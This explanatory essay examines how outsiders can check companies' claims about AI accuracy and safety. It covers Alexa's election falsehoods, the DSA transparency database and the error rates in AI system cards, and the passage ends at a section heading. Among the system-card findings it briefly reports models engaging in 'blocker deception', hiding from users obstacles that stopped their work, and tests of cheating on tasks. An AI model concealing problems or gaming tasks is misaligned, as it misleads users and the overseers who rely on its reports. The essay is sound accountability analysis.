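# How outsiders can check AI companies' claims about accuracy and safety

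## What an assurance claim says, and what would count as checking it

An AI assistant is a product that answers users' questions, nowadays with a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text how to produce more of it. Older voice assistants such as Amazon's original Alexa, which mostly looked up its answers, are also AI assistants. An assurance claim is a company's public statement that its assistant is accurate or safe, or that the company has a working process to make it so. Customers, journalists and regulators mostly have to take these claims on trust, because the logs, test results and staff needed to check them are inside the company.

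Outsiders have tried to check AI companies' claims by reading what the companies publish, putting questions to the public product, sending in auditors and going to court. How well any of these methods works depends first on what the company has claimed, which is often less than it seems. A statement Amazon made about Alexa in 2023 is a good example.

### Amazon's statement about Alexa

The Washington Post's *Amazon's Alexa has been claiming the 2020 election was stolen* (2023) reported that when reporters asked the assistant about fraud in the 2020 US presidential election, it said the election was "stolen by a massive amount of election fraud" and cited the video site Rumble. Alexa also said that Donald Trump won Pennsylvania, citing "an Alexa answers contributor" (Amazon collects some answers from customers). Several investigations had found no evidence of fraud. When asked simply who won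 the election, Alexa answered correctly and cited Reuters.

An Amazon spokeswoman replied that these were errors, delivered "a small number of times", which Amazon fixed quickly once it heard of them. She added that the company continually audits and improves its systems for "detecting and blocking inaccurate content". By then Alexa was declining to answer the questions the newspaper had sent to Amazon, but other questions still produced claims of fraud.

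Eight months later the Washington Post, which Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos owns, tested Alexa again. Its *Microsoft, Google and Amazon chatbots can't say who won the 2020 election* (2024) reported that Alexa could now name Joe Biden as the winner, but that a small change of wording, such as asking whether Trump won in 2020, produced polling data or the result of a 2024 primary. This time Amazon's spokeswoman said that the company continually tests Alexa and blocks any response that falls short of "our high accuracy bar", but she did not say how accurate a response had to be.

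In September 2024 a video spread of Alexa refusing to give reasons to vote for Trump and then offering several for Kamala Harris. Reporters got the same result on two models of Amazon's Echo speaker and a different set of muddled answers on a third, according to Fox Business' *Amazon Alexa gives starkly different answers*. Amazon called it an error that it had quickly fixed, and repeated its 2023 statement almost word for word, with one change. In 2023 the systems it continually audits were meant to block inaccurate content, and now they were meant to block "content that violates its policies". That is a different standard, because a policy can allow false answers and prohibit true ones.

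The next month, after a tip from a reader, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked Alexa about claims it had already debunked. Alexa, citing Full Fact as the source, said that a research facility in Alaska had generated the recent Northern Lights, that members of parliament can claim £50 for a breakfast, and that Keir Starmer had announced a diplomatic boycott of Israel. The errors probably arose because Full Fact's articles open with a box stating the claim and a second box giving the verdict, and Alexa had apparently read out the first box. Amazon said it was working on the problem, and later the same day Full Fact could no longer reproduce the errors.

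The charity then tried new questions. Full Fact's *Amazon's Alexa has been giving more incorrect answers attributed to fact checkers* (2024) lists five false answers that Alexa credited to fact checkers in Australia and the Philippines, and two false or misleading ones that it credited to other websites. Alexa answered many other questions correctly or not at all. Amazon replied that the wrong responses had occurred "a very small number of times", that it had fixed them once told, and that it was working on any similar issues. The five answers credited to fact checkers were gone the next day. Five days after the test, Alexa was still giving a false answer about the marriage of Anthony Fauci, the US infectious disease expert, though it is unclear whether Amazon knew about that one.

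Amazon does not appear to have published an audit report, error rate or count of corrected answers for Alexa, or anything else that would let a reader test these statements. Amazon's *Generative AI Development Disclosure*, which covers voice assistants, mentions human and automated evaluation, monitoring metrics and periodic assessments "as appropriate for the service", but gives no results. Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) gives a fuller account of the company's AI safety work, but it is about the Nova models rather than Alexa.

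### Taking the statement apart

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) defines a claim as verifiable if it is precise enough to be false and if evidence and arguments can bear on how likely it is to be true. The paper mainly criticizes AI developers' claims for being too vague to assess with public information. It borrows a remedy from safety engineering in aviation and nuclear power, where a company must set out its claim, its evidence, and the argument that connects them. Amazon implied that Alexa is reliable on elections and offered evidence of a sort ("we audit"), but it did not give the argument connecting the two, which requires at least six propositions.

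| Proposition | What would confirm it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| An audit exists | Dated reports, a named team, staff who can describe the work | Records or testimony showing that staff only respond to complaints |
| It runs continually | A schedule and a log of completed rounds | Long gaps, or rounds that follow only bad press |
| It covers the answers that users get | The sampling frame, meaning the full list of answers from which reviewers draw | Topics, devices or languages missing from that list |
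| "Inaccurate" has a fixed meaning | Written rules, and reviewers who reach the same verdict separately | No rules, or frequent disagreement between reviewers |
| The checks catch most errors | A high catch rate, meaning the share of all wrong answers that the company's own checks find | A random sample with many errors that the checks missed |
| Errors disappear quickly | Times of the first wrong answer, its discovery and its correction, plus retests | The same falsehood under new wording or on another device |

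Read literally, Amazon's statement covers only the first two, and only in a weak form. Amazon says that it audits its *systems for detecting* bad content. The statement would be true if an engineer reviewed a filter's settings every week and never looked at an answer.

A little evidence has leaked out on some of the other propositions, including coverage. After the Harris episode, Amazon privately briefed staff of the House Judiciary Committee, and *Amazon Alexa's pro-Harris responses weren't pre-programmed* gives details that an unnamed source passed to Fox Business. Amazon's staff write manual overrides, which are fixed replies that replace Alexa's usual answers. They had written them for Trump and Biden but not for Harris, because hardly anyone was asking about her. Alexa had received 225 requests for reasons to vote for her in 43 days, against 14,000 for Trump. Deciding by volume is a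 reasonable way to ration staff time, but it leaves rare questions without overrides, and those are the questions nobody has checked yet.

The same figures show why the phrase "a small number of times" can mislead. Compared with all the questions people asked Alexa in six weeks, 225 is tiny, but the chance of a bad answer may have been high for people who asked that particular question. An error count means little unless the company also says how many answers it covers and whether it includes errors that nobody reported.

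Whether an error was "quickly fixed" depends on when you start counting and what you count as a fix. According to the same source, Amazon noticed the problem within an hour of the video going up and had an override in place within two. That is fast, but Harris had entered the race on July 21 and the video appeared on September 3, so Alexa may have been giving such answers for six weeks before anyone at Amazon noticed. In 2023 and again in 2024, Amazon's first remedy was to block the question, which removes the false answer but leaves the user with no answer. A company could count that as a success or a failure, and Amazon has not published its rules for deciding.

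### Why a true claim can sit beside a bad product

"We audit our answers" is a process claim, a claim that the company does something. "Fewer than 1% of our answers are wrong" is an outcome claim, about what results. The first does not imply the second, and some invented figures make the gap plain. Suppose an assistant gives 100 million answers a month and 2% of them are wrong, which makes 2 million wrong answers. Reviewers check a random 50,000 answers, find the 1,000 or so errors among them, and correct every one. The process claim is entirely true. The catch rate is 1,000 in 2 million, or 0.05%, and unless each correction also repairs many similar answers, users will notice no difference. (An outsider would know neither figure. Estimating a catch rate takes a random sample of answers that the company's own checks have passed.)

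There is decent evidence that Amazon does check Alexa's accuracy. The Washington Post's *Amazon's Alexa favored Harris over Trump after AI upgrade* (2024) reports that, according to internal documents, Amazon added a component called Info LLM in late 2023 to make Alexa more accurate and then saw fewer errors on political questions, which implies that it was counting them. In early 2025 Amazon was reportedly holding back an upgraded Alexa because of incorrect answers (PYMNTS, *Amazon Reportedly Delaying Updated Alexa Over Incorrect Answers*), which would mean that internal tests can delay a product. Yet Info LLM also produced the answers favoring Harris. So the checking was probably real and may have improved Alexa's average accuracy, but Alexa still failed in public on a question that any political reporter would have thought to try.

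A company with no audit could still have an excellent product. Wrong answers reported in the press don't show that an audit never happened, though Amazon's critics sometimes write as if they do. They are evidence against the good performance that people may assume when a company mentions an audit.

### Where false answers come from

The wrong answers Alexa gave in 2023 about the 2020 election probably came from a kind of fault that predates language models. The Decoder's *Amazon's Alexa cites an unverified source claiming the 2020 election was stolen* attributes them to bad sources rather than to a language model, and the errors that Full Fact found also look like faulty lookup. Language models can also produce errors without drawing on a bad source.

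A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text, and the software around it picks one, piece by piece. Training rewards the model for matching the text it has seen. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show that this produces errors even if every sentence in the training text is true. They compare two tasks: writing a statement, and judging whether a given statement is valid. For the second task they use a test set that is half valid statements and half random errors, and they count the model as calling a statement valid when it gives that statement more than a certain probability. Then

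error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of possible valid and false statements, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are out of line with the training text, which is usually little at this stage. Take birthdays. No pattern connects people to their birthdays, so for someone absent from the training text the model can only guess which date is valid, and its error rate in judging is high. Each person also has 364 wrong birthdays for one right one, so |V|/|E| is tiny. The right-hand side is therefore large. One consequence is that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

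Later training reduces such errors without ending them, and Kalai and colleagues attribute those that remain to the way developers grade their models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would raise the average score only if the chance of being right were above 50%. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reviews two further explanations. One is that human raters prefer answers that agree with them, which trains models to please them. The other is a mathematical result implying that no language model can be right on every possible input. The paper also cites evidence that larger models carry signals of their own uncertainty that a company could use. It is sensible to ask a company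 to state its error rate on a specified kind of question, since it cannot promise zero errors.

The same question can get different answers, most simply because a model usually picks each piece of text partly by chance. Kalai and colleagues asked a model three times for Kalai's birthday, to be given only if known, and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, since the birthday is in the autumn. Wording also matters, as the Washington Post found, and so does how the question reaches the system. A Notebookcheck reviewer asked Alexa+, the language-model version of Alexa that Amazon began rolling out in 2025, about an Austrian lake popular with divers, and it answered that the lake was only a few metres deep. When he repeated the question in the Alexa app to get a screenshot, he got the right answer every time. On a 2026 podcast of the Association for Advancing Automation, Amazon's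 Daniel Rausch described Alexa as a system of many models, with "a bunch of them" enforcing guardrails.

One recording of a false answer proves that the error happened, but not how often it happens. One correct answer after a promised fix proves even less, because the error may still occur at other times.

### The terms for checking

An evaluation measures how a product performs. For example, someone might ask Alexa 500 election questions and count the wrong answers. An audit compares evidence with a standard set in advance, called the audit criteria, and reaches a conclusion. If Amazon has a rule that staff must correct a reported falsehood within a day, an auditor could use the records to determine whether they do. People also use "audit" loosely. According to the source on the House briefing, Amazon had "audited its system" after the Harris episode, which may have meant only that engineers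 looked for other gaps.

Auditors also state how sure they are, using one of two standard levels. Reasonable assurance is a positive statement, made with high but not absolute confidence, that a claim is materially correct, such as "in our opinion, the company's reported error rate of 0.8% is fairly stated." Limited assurance is a weaker statement that the auditor found no sign of a material error, such as "nothing came to our attention to suggest that the 0.8% is wrong." Limited assurance takes less work, and a hurried reader can easily mistake it for reasonable assurance.

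What a checker can conclude also depends on their access. An outside test uses only what any customer can use, as when Full Fact's staff questioned an Alexa device. Such a test can catch a false answer or show that a fix fails when the question is reworded, but Full Fact could not tell how many users had heard the errors or for how long. Those facts are in Amazon's logs, and reading them requires inside access, meaning access to non-public material or staff. An auditor with that access could grade a random sample from a month of Alexa's answers. A company briefing is a poor substitute for such an audit. Fox Business' *Rep. Jim Jordan requests Amazon briefing over Alexa's Trump censorship* lists what the committee's chairman wanted to know, including how long the error had lasted and why Americans should trust the correction. According to the only public account of the meeting, his staff got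 figures that Amazon had counted itself. Regulators have stronger powers, which they used in a 2023 US case over Alexa voice recordings, but nobody has yet used such powers to find out how often Alexa is wrong.

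## What social media companies reported about themselves

Social media companies have published figures about their own conduct for more than fifteen years, so there is a long record of how well such figures stand up. The usual name for a periodic publication of this kind is a transparency report. The early ones were mostly about governments. In the 2000s Yahoo handed user data to the Chinese government, which imprisoned two dissidents, and digital rights groups began pressing companies to disclose such dealings. Google published the first transparency report in 2010, with figures on the requests it got from governments. Twitter followed in 2012, and the practice spread after Edward Snowden's leaks about US surveillance, according to Urman and Makhortykh (2023), in *How transparent are transparency reports?*

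*Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) describes the early reports as a way for platforms to distance themselves from governments and win back users' trust. A high number of requests made the government that sent them look bad, and the company could present itself as the one disclosing them.

Around 2018, social media companies began to report on their own decisions. The Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consulting firm had collected data on millions of Facebook users without their informed consent, had drawn attention to how the companies ran their platforms. By 2019 the major platforms were publishing their rules and some figures on content moderation, which means removing or restricting users' posts and suspending their accounts. The figures had large gaps. The think tank New America pointed out that Twitter gave the number of accounts it had acted against but not the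 amount of content it had removed.

### The Santa Clara Principles

In May 2018 a small group of academics, lawyers and activists published the Santa Clara Principles on Transparency and Accountability in Content Moderation, a standard for companies to meet. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, was one of the organizations behind it. EFF's *Santa Clara Principles Open Consultation Report* (2021) reprints the original text, which has three parts, headed numbers, notice and appeal.

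The first part asks companies to publish how many posts and accounts people or software flagged as possible violations, and how many posts the company then removed and accounts it suspended. Companies should break these numbers down by the rule violated, the format (text, image, video and so on), who or what raised the flag, and the location of the flaggers and affected users. The report should come out regularly, ideally every quarter, as a machine-readable file that anyone may reuse.

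Under the part on notice, a company that removes a post or suspends an account should tell the user which post broke the rules, which clause it broke, how the company found it and how to appeal. The user should be able to read this notice even after losing the account. People who flag content should get a log of their reports and the outcomes, and the company should publish detailed rules with examples of what is and isn't allowed.

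The authors wanted users who appealed to have their case reviewed by a person who had no part in the first decision, to be able to add information, and to receive the result with reasons. They thought review by an independent outside body might also become important in the long term.

A larger coalition revised the text in December 2021, after a consultation that drew nearly thirty detailed submissions from about eighteen countries. The revised Santa Clara Principles apply to any penalty, such as showing a post to fewer people, and to any content that users supply, including advertisements. They open with five general principles for companies of every size:

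- respect human rights and due process throughout
- publish clear rules
- use moderators who understand the language and culture of what they judge
- disclose any part that governments play in decisions
- make sure that the moderation systems work reliably

The largest companies should also publish a much longer list of numbers. These cover appeals and how many succeeded, posts that the company restored without an appeal, hate speech decisions broken down by targeted group, removals during crises such as wars, demands from each government and how many the company met, and the accuracy of automated moderation, with any differences between languages. Users should also be able to appeal when a company leaves up a post they flagged. Under a new section, governments should publish their own demands and stop preventing companies from publishing them.

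The revision is much milder about verifying these numbers. It only encourages companies to share data about accuracy and to open their systems to periodic external audits. The coalition also asked states, in the Santa Clara Principles' *A Note to Regulators*, not to turn the principles directly into law.

### Twelve endorsements and one company that complied

A company could endorse the principles without complying with them. In 2019 *Who Has Your Back?*, EFF's regular scorecard, by Crocker, Gebhart and colleagues, assessed 16 platforms and found that 12 endorsed the principles. Endorsement was one of the scorecard's six criteria, which roughly follow the principles. Only Reddit met all six, while Apple's App Store and the software site GitHub met five. Eleven platforms let users appeal, but only four promised adequate notice of the decisions users could appeal, and only Reddit published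 how many appeals it received.

Even these results may make the companies look better than they were, because EFF graded public statements rather than conduct. EFF had a sensible reason for this, since a company cannot quietly drop a policy it has published. But it meant that Apple earned two stars for reporting government takedown requests by promising to include them in future reports.

In 2021, EFF still counted twelve endorsers, and Reddit was still the only company that had implemented the original principles in full. EFF described the three largest platforms, Facebook, YouTube and Twitter, as "significantly lacking". Urman and Makhortykh later checked 13 reports from ten companies, including Reddit, against the longer list of numbers in the 2021 version of the principles. According to Fast Company Middle East, they found that none of the companies fully followed the principles. Snapchat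 fully met the request for total numbers of posts and accounts it had acted against, which most of the others met only in part. Telegram, WeChat and several other big platforms were missing from the comparison because they published no reports.

### Why removals say little without prevalence

Even if every company had complied in full, readers would know how many posts each had removed but not how many bad posts stayed up. If a platform removes 10 million hateful posts in one quarter and 20 million in the next, the published counts alone don't show whether its detection improved, users posted twice as much hate, the company widened its definition of hate, or a new filter deleted harmless posts by mistake.

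Prevalence, the share of views that are of content that breaks the rules, is a better measure. Facebook began publishing estimates of it for some kinds of content in 2018. The company draws a random sample of views rather than posts, so a post that a million people saw is far more likely to be sampled than one that ten people saw. Human reviewers check whether the content in each sampled view breaks the rules, and the share that does is the estimate for the whole platform. If reviewers found 100 violations in 100,000 views, the estimate would be 0.1%, which on a platform with 50 billion views would mean about 50 million views of violating content. (Facebook's real sampling is more elaborate, since for some rules it samples more heavily where violations are likely.) Facebook's first estimate for hate speech, for the third quarter of 2020, was 0.10% to 0.11% of views.

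Prevalence helps readers interpret the number of removals. If removals double while prevalence falls, the company is probably catching more. If both double, the platform probably has more hate on it and the company is struggling to keep up.

However, prevalence depends on the company's own rules and reviewers. A narrower definition of hate speech would lower the figure without changing what users see. Small labelling mistakes also matter a great deal when violations are rare. If the true prevalence is 0.1% and reviewers wrongly mark one harmless view in a thousand as a violation, the estimate is about twice the true figure. A worldwide average can also hide a country where prevalence is ten times higher. To check for any of these problems, an outsider would need to see the sample and the labels.

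### Two outside checks on Facebook

Meta, Facebook's parent company, eventually hired the accounting firm EY to examine the figures for the last quarter of 2021 in its enforcement report, which contains the prevalence estimates. EY concluded that Meta had calculated the figures according to the specified criteria and that they were fairly stated in all material respects. Meta published the result in May 2022.

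EY gave reasonable assurance, the stronger of the two standard levels, so it is unlikely that Meta invented or badly miscalculated its numbers for the single quarter the opinion covers. But EY could only confirm that Meta had counted hate speech by Meta's own definition. EY gave no opinion on whether that definition is a good one or whether Meta was removing enough.

A case in Germany had already shown how much a company's reported figures depend on what it chooses to count. The Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) required large platforms to publish a report every six months on the complaints they received about unlawful content. For the first half of 2018, Facebook reported complaints about 1,704 posts, while YouTube and Twitter each reported more than 200,000. Facebook had a separate form for NetzDG complaints, which was hard to find, and its total left out most of the complaints made through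 the ordinary reporting button. In July 2019, Germany's Federal Office of Justice fined the company €2 million for under-reporting. Facebook replied that its reports complied with the law and that the law was unclear.

Facebook may well have counted the forms correctly. Anyone comparing the three companies' reports could see that its total was strangely low, but it took an authority with legal powers to decide that the total was incomplete.

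### What the EU made compulsory

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online services to publish transparency reports, whose required contents depend on the type and size of the service. Article 15 requires all intermediary services to report once a year on government orders, notices of illegal content, moderation on their own initiative, user complaints and their use of automated systems. Article 24 requires online platforms to add user numbers and information on disputes. Article 42 covers platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as very large. They must report twice a year and also describe their moderation staff, give their number of users in each member state, and state how accurate their automated moderation is in each official EU language.

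At first, companies chose their own formats, which made the reports hard to compare. Common templates have been in force since 1 July 2025, and the first reports to use them cover the second half of that year.

The more unusual part of the law is a public database. Whenever a platform restricts a post or an account, it must give the user a statement of reasons (Article 17) and send a copy to the Commission's database "without undue delay" (Article 24). The largest platforms began doing so in September 2023, and others joined in February 2024. Each record covers one decision and includes the date, the ground for the decision, the type of content, the penalty, and whether software was used to find the content or decide what to do about it. According to Zornetta, the database holds more than nine billion records.

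Outsiders can now add up the individual decisions on record and check whether they match the totals in the company's own report, which nobody could do with the voluntary reports. They still can't judge whether a decision was right, because no record contains the post itself. Platforms also can't update a record when they reverse a decision on appeal.

### Comparing the database with the reports

Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023) made the first systematic comparison in *The DSA Transparency Database*. They compared all 353 million records that eight social networks submitted to the database in its first 100 days with the companies' latest reports. The periods overlapped only in part, so small differences mean little, but some were larger.

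X, formerly Twitter, did worst. In its report, it listed about 2 million actions over 54 days and attributed 74% of those against accounts and 37% of those against content to automated means. In the database, it entered only 466,400 decisions over 100 days and marked all of them as made without automation. It also dated every decision to the day the content appeared and labelled 99.8% of the content as synthetic media, a category meant for things like AI-generated images. It is very hard to believe that human moderators found and judged all of it on the day it appeared.

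TikTok reported that 45% of its content removals were automatic, but the figure in the database was 95%. Facebook and Instagram reported that 94% and 98% of their removals were automatic, but neither marked any record in the database as fully automated. Meta's staff check how accurate its software is, and the company may have counted that as human involvement. Trujillo and colleagues disagree with counting it that way because no human takes part in the decision itself.

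At least one mismatch looks like an honest mistake. Snapchat attributed a few hundred decisions to "trusted flaggers", organizations that EU countries appoint to report illegal content, before any country had appointed one. Snapchat already had an internal programme with the same name.

The common templates should have made such muddles rarer. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) compared eight platforms' first reports using the templates with the 630 million records those platforms submitted for the second half of 2025. The table gives two of their comparisons, and each pair of numbers should in principle match. The first covers decisions that a company took on its own initiative under its own terms (for YouTube, excluding advertisements). The second covers decisions that followed notices of illegal content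 from the public.

| Platform | Own initiative, database | Own initiative, report | After notices, database | After notices, report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million | 186,213 | 155,213 |
| Instagram | 53.09 million | 55.92 million | 81,599 | 89,275 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 million | 184.34 million | 335 | 1,362 |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million | 59,412 | 95,993 |
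| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million | 24,570 | 484 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million | 1,755,538 | 2,961 |
| YouTube | 0.17 million | 29.95 million | 210,933 | 418,761 |
| X | none | 20.87 million | none | 388,095 |

For Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest, the numbers of own-initiative decisions in the company's report and in the database are within 10% of each other. YouTube's report has more than 170 times as many as the database. Snapchat's report has far more own-initiative decisions than the database but far fewer notice-based ones, so Snapchat may have sorted the same decisions differently in the two places. But that can't fully explain the mismatch, because Snapchat submitted only 2.45 million records of any kind to the database, and its report has nearly 20 million own-initiative decisions alone.

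The details can also conflict when the totals nearly match. YouTube's report and the database differ by less than 2% in the number of decisions on advertisements, but the report lists a much larger share of them as automated. Pinterest reported very high levels of fully automated moderation, but in the database it recorded 99% of its decisions as only partly automated and as involving content that software had not detected.

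X had not improved much in two years. It still recorded nearly all its decisions as made without automation and on the day the content appeared. Half of its records reached the database more than 30 days after the decision, and it submitted nothing on 52 days of the half-year. X's reports, however, were among the more detailed and consistent, and Trujillo and colleagues suspect that separate teams produce the reports and the database records.

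### Accuracy figures that hide the misses

The new reports also show how often an automated system is correct, which is close to what users of an AI assistant would want to know. The templates include three measures. Accuracy is the share of all the system's judgments that are correct. Precision is the share of the items it flagged that really did break the rules. Recall, or the catch rate, is the share of all rule-breaking items that it flagged.

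Most platforms reported accuracy above 90%, and Facebook's rounded to 100%. But Facebook's recall was 52%, so its software missed almost half of the violations. YouTube reported 98.9% accuracy for users' content and 0.15% recall.

These numbers can all be correct at once, because most content is harmless and accuracy counts each harmless item left alone as a correct decision. If YouTube's three figures describe the same set of items, they imply that about 1.1% of those items broke the rules. A filter that never flagged anything would then have been right about the other 98.9%, which is the accuracy YouTube reported. YouTube also reported a recall of 99.96% for advertisements, and Trujillo and colleagues question whether the two recall figures are comparable, so the low one doesn't establish that YouTube's moderation catches almost nothing. But a company that publishes only its accuracy tells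 readers almost nothing, as does an AI company that announces only that its safety filter is 99% accurate.

The law requires these figures for each of the EU's 24 official languages, since software that works well in English may work badly in Maltese. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24, and X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead, and Pinterest gave neither. Snapchat explained that it generally doesn't track the language of what users post.

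The Commission knows about these problems. On 2 December 2026 it held a workshop with the very large services and the national authorities that help enforce the DSA. According to the European Commission's *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act*, they discussed the format of the reports, the labels for types of violation, data quality, and inconsistencies in how companies apply the two instruments. The Commission said that the data must be complete, accurate and comparable, and the participants said they were committed to publishing the most accurate data possible. The Commission's account does not name any company or set a deadline. A workshop is a mild response to gaps as wide as those in the table, especially since the independent auditors required by the DSA have also found faults in the published reports.

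### What two self-reports can prove about each other

When two records from the same company contradict each other, either at least one is wrong or they measure different things. An outsider can find such contradictions with public files and a spreadsheet, without the company's cooperation. This is an improvement over the voluntary reports, and it gives a regulator a precise question to ask. But the comparison alone does not show which record to believe. Trujillo and colleagues say the published data cannot show whether the mismatches come from plain errors, different readings of the law, different ways of counting or separate computer systems. X's reports seem more credible than its database records because they are fuller and more consistent, but nobody has compared either with what X's moderators and software actually did.

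If a single internal log feeds both the report and the database, a fault in the log will appear in both and the totals will still match. Facebook's two sets of figures may therefore be close because both are right, or because both come from the same source. Agreement between records that separate teams compiled from separate systems would be much better evidence, but outsiders rarely know how a company produced its numbers. This kind of check also cannot detect a decision that the company left out of both records.

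Figures from outside a company can sometimes help check its claims. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands. According to official EU statistics, the country has 18 million residents, 8.5 million enterprises and about 2 million foreign tourists a month. Google says the number of users should not generally exceed the population plus the number of businesses. The YouTube figure is therefore almost certainly too high as a count of distinct users, and Google concedes that it may count some people more than once when they use several devices. No such independent figure exists for moderation decisions, because only the company sees them all.

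Neither record includes the posts that a company never acted on. A platform could log every removal and report the exact total while most of the hate speech on it stayed up.

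## What AI companies report about their assistants

AI companies' main disclosure about their assistants is the system card, a document that a company publishes with a new model to describe its tests and their results. (Some companies call it a model card or a safety report.) A system card mostly describes a model just before release, so readers can learn how the model did on the company's own tests but not how often the assistant misled people afterward. AI companies publish nothing quite like the removal totals in social media companies' transparency reports, which cover a period such as the second half of 2025.

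### What each company publishes

OpenAI probably publishes the most about factual errors. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has chapters on harmful requests, health questions, honesty towards users, and hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up). The hallucinations chapter contains one test, on cases that users flagged. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update on two cheaper models, includes the same test. In September, OpenAI started a voluntary scheme for disclosing misalignment, which roughly means a model acting against its developer's intentions. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with six reports on worrying behavior from the previous six months.

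Some of what OpenAI discloses is unflattering. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newest models did worse than GPT-6 Astra on two tests of "blocker deception", where a model doesn't tell the user about an obstacle that stopped its work.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages, many of them about severe dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of human control. This is a big change from April 2025, when Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model and an AI governance expert called the report "meager", according to Kahn and Nolan's *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*. Google's results on factual questions are in its shorter model cards. The November 2025 card for Gemini 3 Pro gives a score of 72.1% on SimpleQA Verified, a public set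 of 1,000 short questions.

A score like that does not show how often the model was wrong, because a model can also decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, the larger question set from which Google's researchers made theirs. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly, got 75% wrong and declined almost none. Its successor answered 22% correctly, got 26% wrong and declined 52%. Anyone comparing only accuracy would choose o4-mini, even though it made nearly three times as many errors.

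Anthropic published a system card for Claude Opus 4 in 2025. The card's summary lists tests covering rule-breaking requests, cheating on tasks, computer use and misalignment, as well as an assessment of the model's welfare, but no test of factual accuracy. Later cards, such as the one for Claude Opus 4.6, add results on sets of hard factual questions.

Since 2024, Microsoft has published a Responsible AI Transparency Report, which mostly describes how the company organizes its testing and oversight. Meta's model cards for Llama list scores on public benchmarks, and outsiders can rerun the tests because anyone can download the models. Microsoft and Meta do not appear to publish error rates for their assistants, nor does Amazon for Alexa.

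| Company | Main publications | Factual error rate | Questions and grader | Can an outsider repeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | System cards, evaluations hub | Yes, on users' conversations and on question sets | OpenAI picks the conversations, and a language model grades | Only on the public question sets |
| Anthropic | System cards, transparency hub | Yes, on sets of hard questions | Partly public questions, graded by a language model | In part |
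| Google | Model cards, safety reports | Usually accuracy instead of errors | Public questions, graded by a language model | Mostly |
| Meta | Model cards, safety framework | None for the Meta AI assistant | Public benchmarks for the models | Yes, for downloadable models |
| Microsoft | Responsible AI Transparency Report | None for Copilot | None | No |
| Amazon | Service cards, G7 report | None for Alexa | None | No |

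The DSA will also require OpenAI to publish the same kinds of figures about ChatGPT as the largest social media platforms publish about their services. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025, far above the law's threshold of 45 million. The stricter duties start four months after designation, so the first full report on ChatGPT should appear in early 2027. Its figures would include a false answer about a medicine only if somebody reported the answer as illegal or the moderation system acted on it.

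### One error rate in detail

OpenAI's most informative figures on everyday use are from its August 2025 *GPT-5 System Card*. The card reports "significant advances in reducing hallucinations", and its chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* compares two GPT-5 models with the models they replaced.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response |
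|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3, which it replaced | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5 main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o, which it replaced | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

OpenAI chose prompts to represent real ChatGPT conversations and let the models search the web. A second language model, also with web access, then picked out the factual claims in each response and marked errors as major or minor. Real conversations are a much better guide than a quiz to what users experience. Web search also affects the results. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* card reports better results for o3 with browsing on SimpleQA and a set of questions about people than o3's own card did. An error rate measured with search on may therefore be too low for someone who uses the model without it.

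The 4.8% counts only responses with a major error. If the first column pools all the claims in the test, 100 responses from GPT-5 thinking contain about 720 correct claims and 34 incorrect ones. Only about five of those responses contain a major error, so most of the incorrect claims must be minor or concentrated in a few very bad responses. OpenAI did not publish the share of responses with any error, which could be anywhere from about 5% to 34%.

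The grader is also a weak point. OpenAI had people check claims that the grader had picked out, and they agreed with the grader on 75% of them. OpenAI's staff reviewed the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than the people. That may be true, but the 75% is very unlikely to come from a random sample of GPT-5 thinking's claims. The grader marked only 4.5% of those claims as wrong, so to disagree with it on a quarter of them, people would have had to mark at least a fifth as wrong, far more than the grader did. OpenAI presumably checked a different mix of claims, which it did not describe.

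OpenAI also did not give the number of conversations, their dates and languages, the rule for choosing them, the grader's instructions, the distinction between major and minor errors, or a margin of error. Without these details, an outsider could write a similar test but could not repeat this one. The comparison between models still deserves more trust than any single percentage in the table, because OpenAI measured all four models in the same way and a fall from 22.0% to 4.8% is too large to blame on a slightly careless grader.

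Even this comparison is valid only within one test. A few months later, OpenAI published a system card for GPT-5.2, again using an AI grader with web access. According to AIgazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%, new data shows*, that card reported that 1.1% of GPT-5 thinking's claims were incorrect, a quarter of the earlier figure, and that 7.3% of its responses had a major error, 1.5 times the earlier figure. The same model did much better on one measure and worse on the other, so the test had probably changed.

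The size of an improvement also depends on which earlier model is used for comparison. GPT-5.1 made more errors than GPT-5, with major errors in 8.8% of responses. GPT-5.2 made major errors in 5.8% of responses, a rate about a third lower than GPT-5.1's but only a fifth lower than GPT-5's.

### Testing on the errors users noticed

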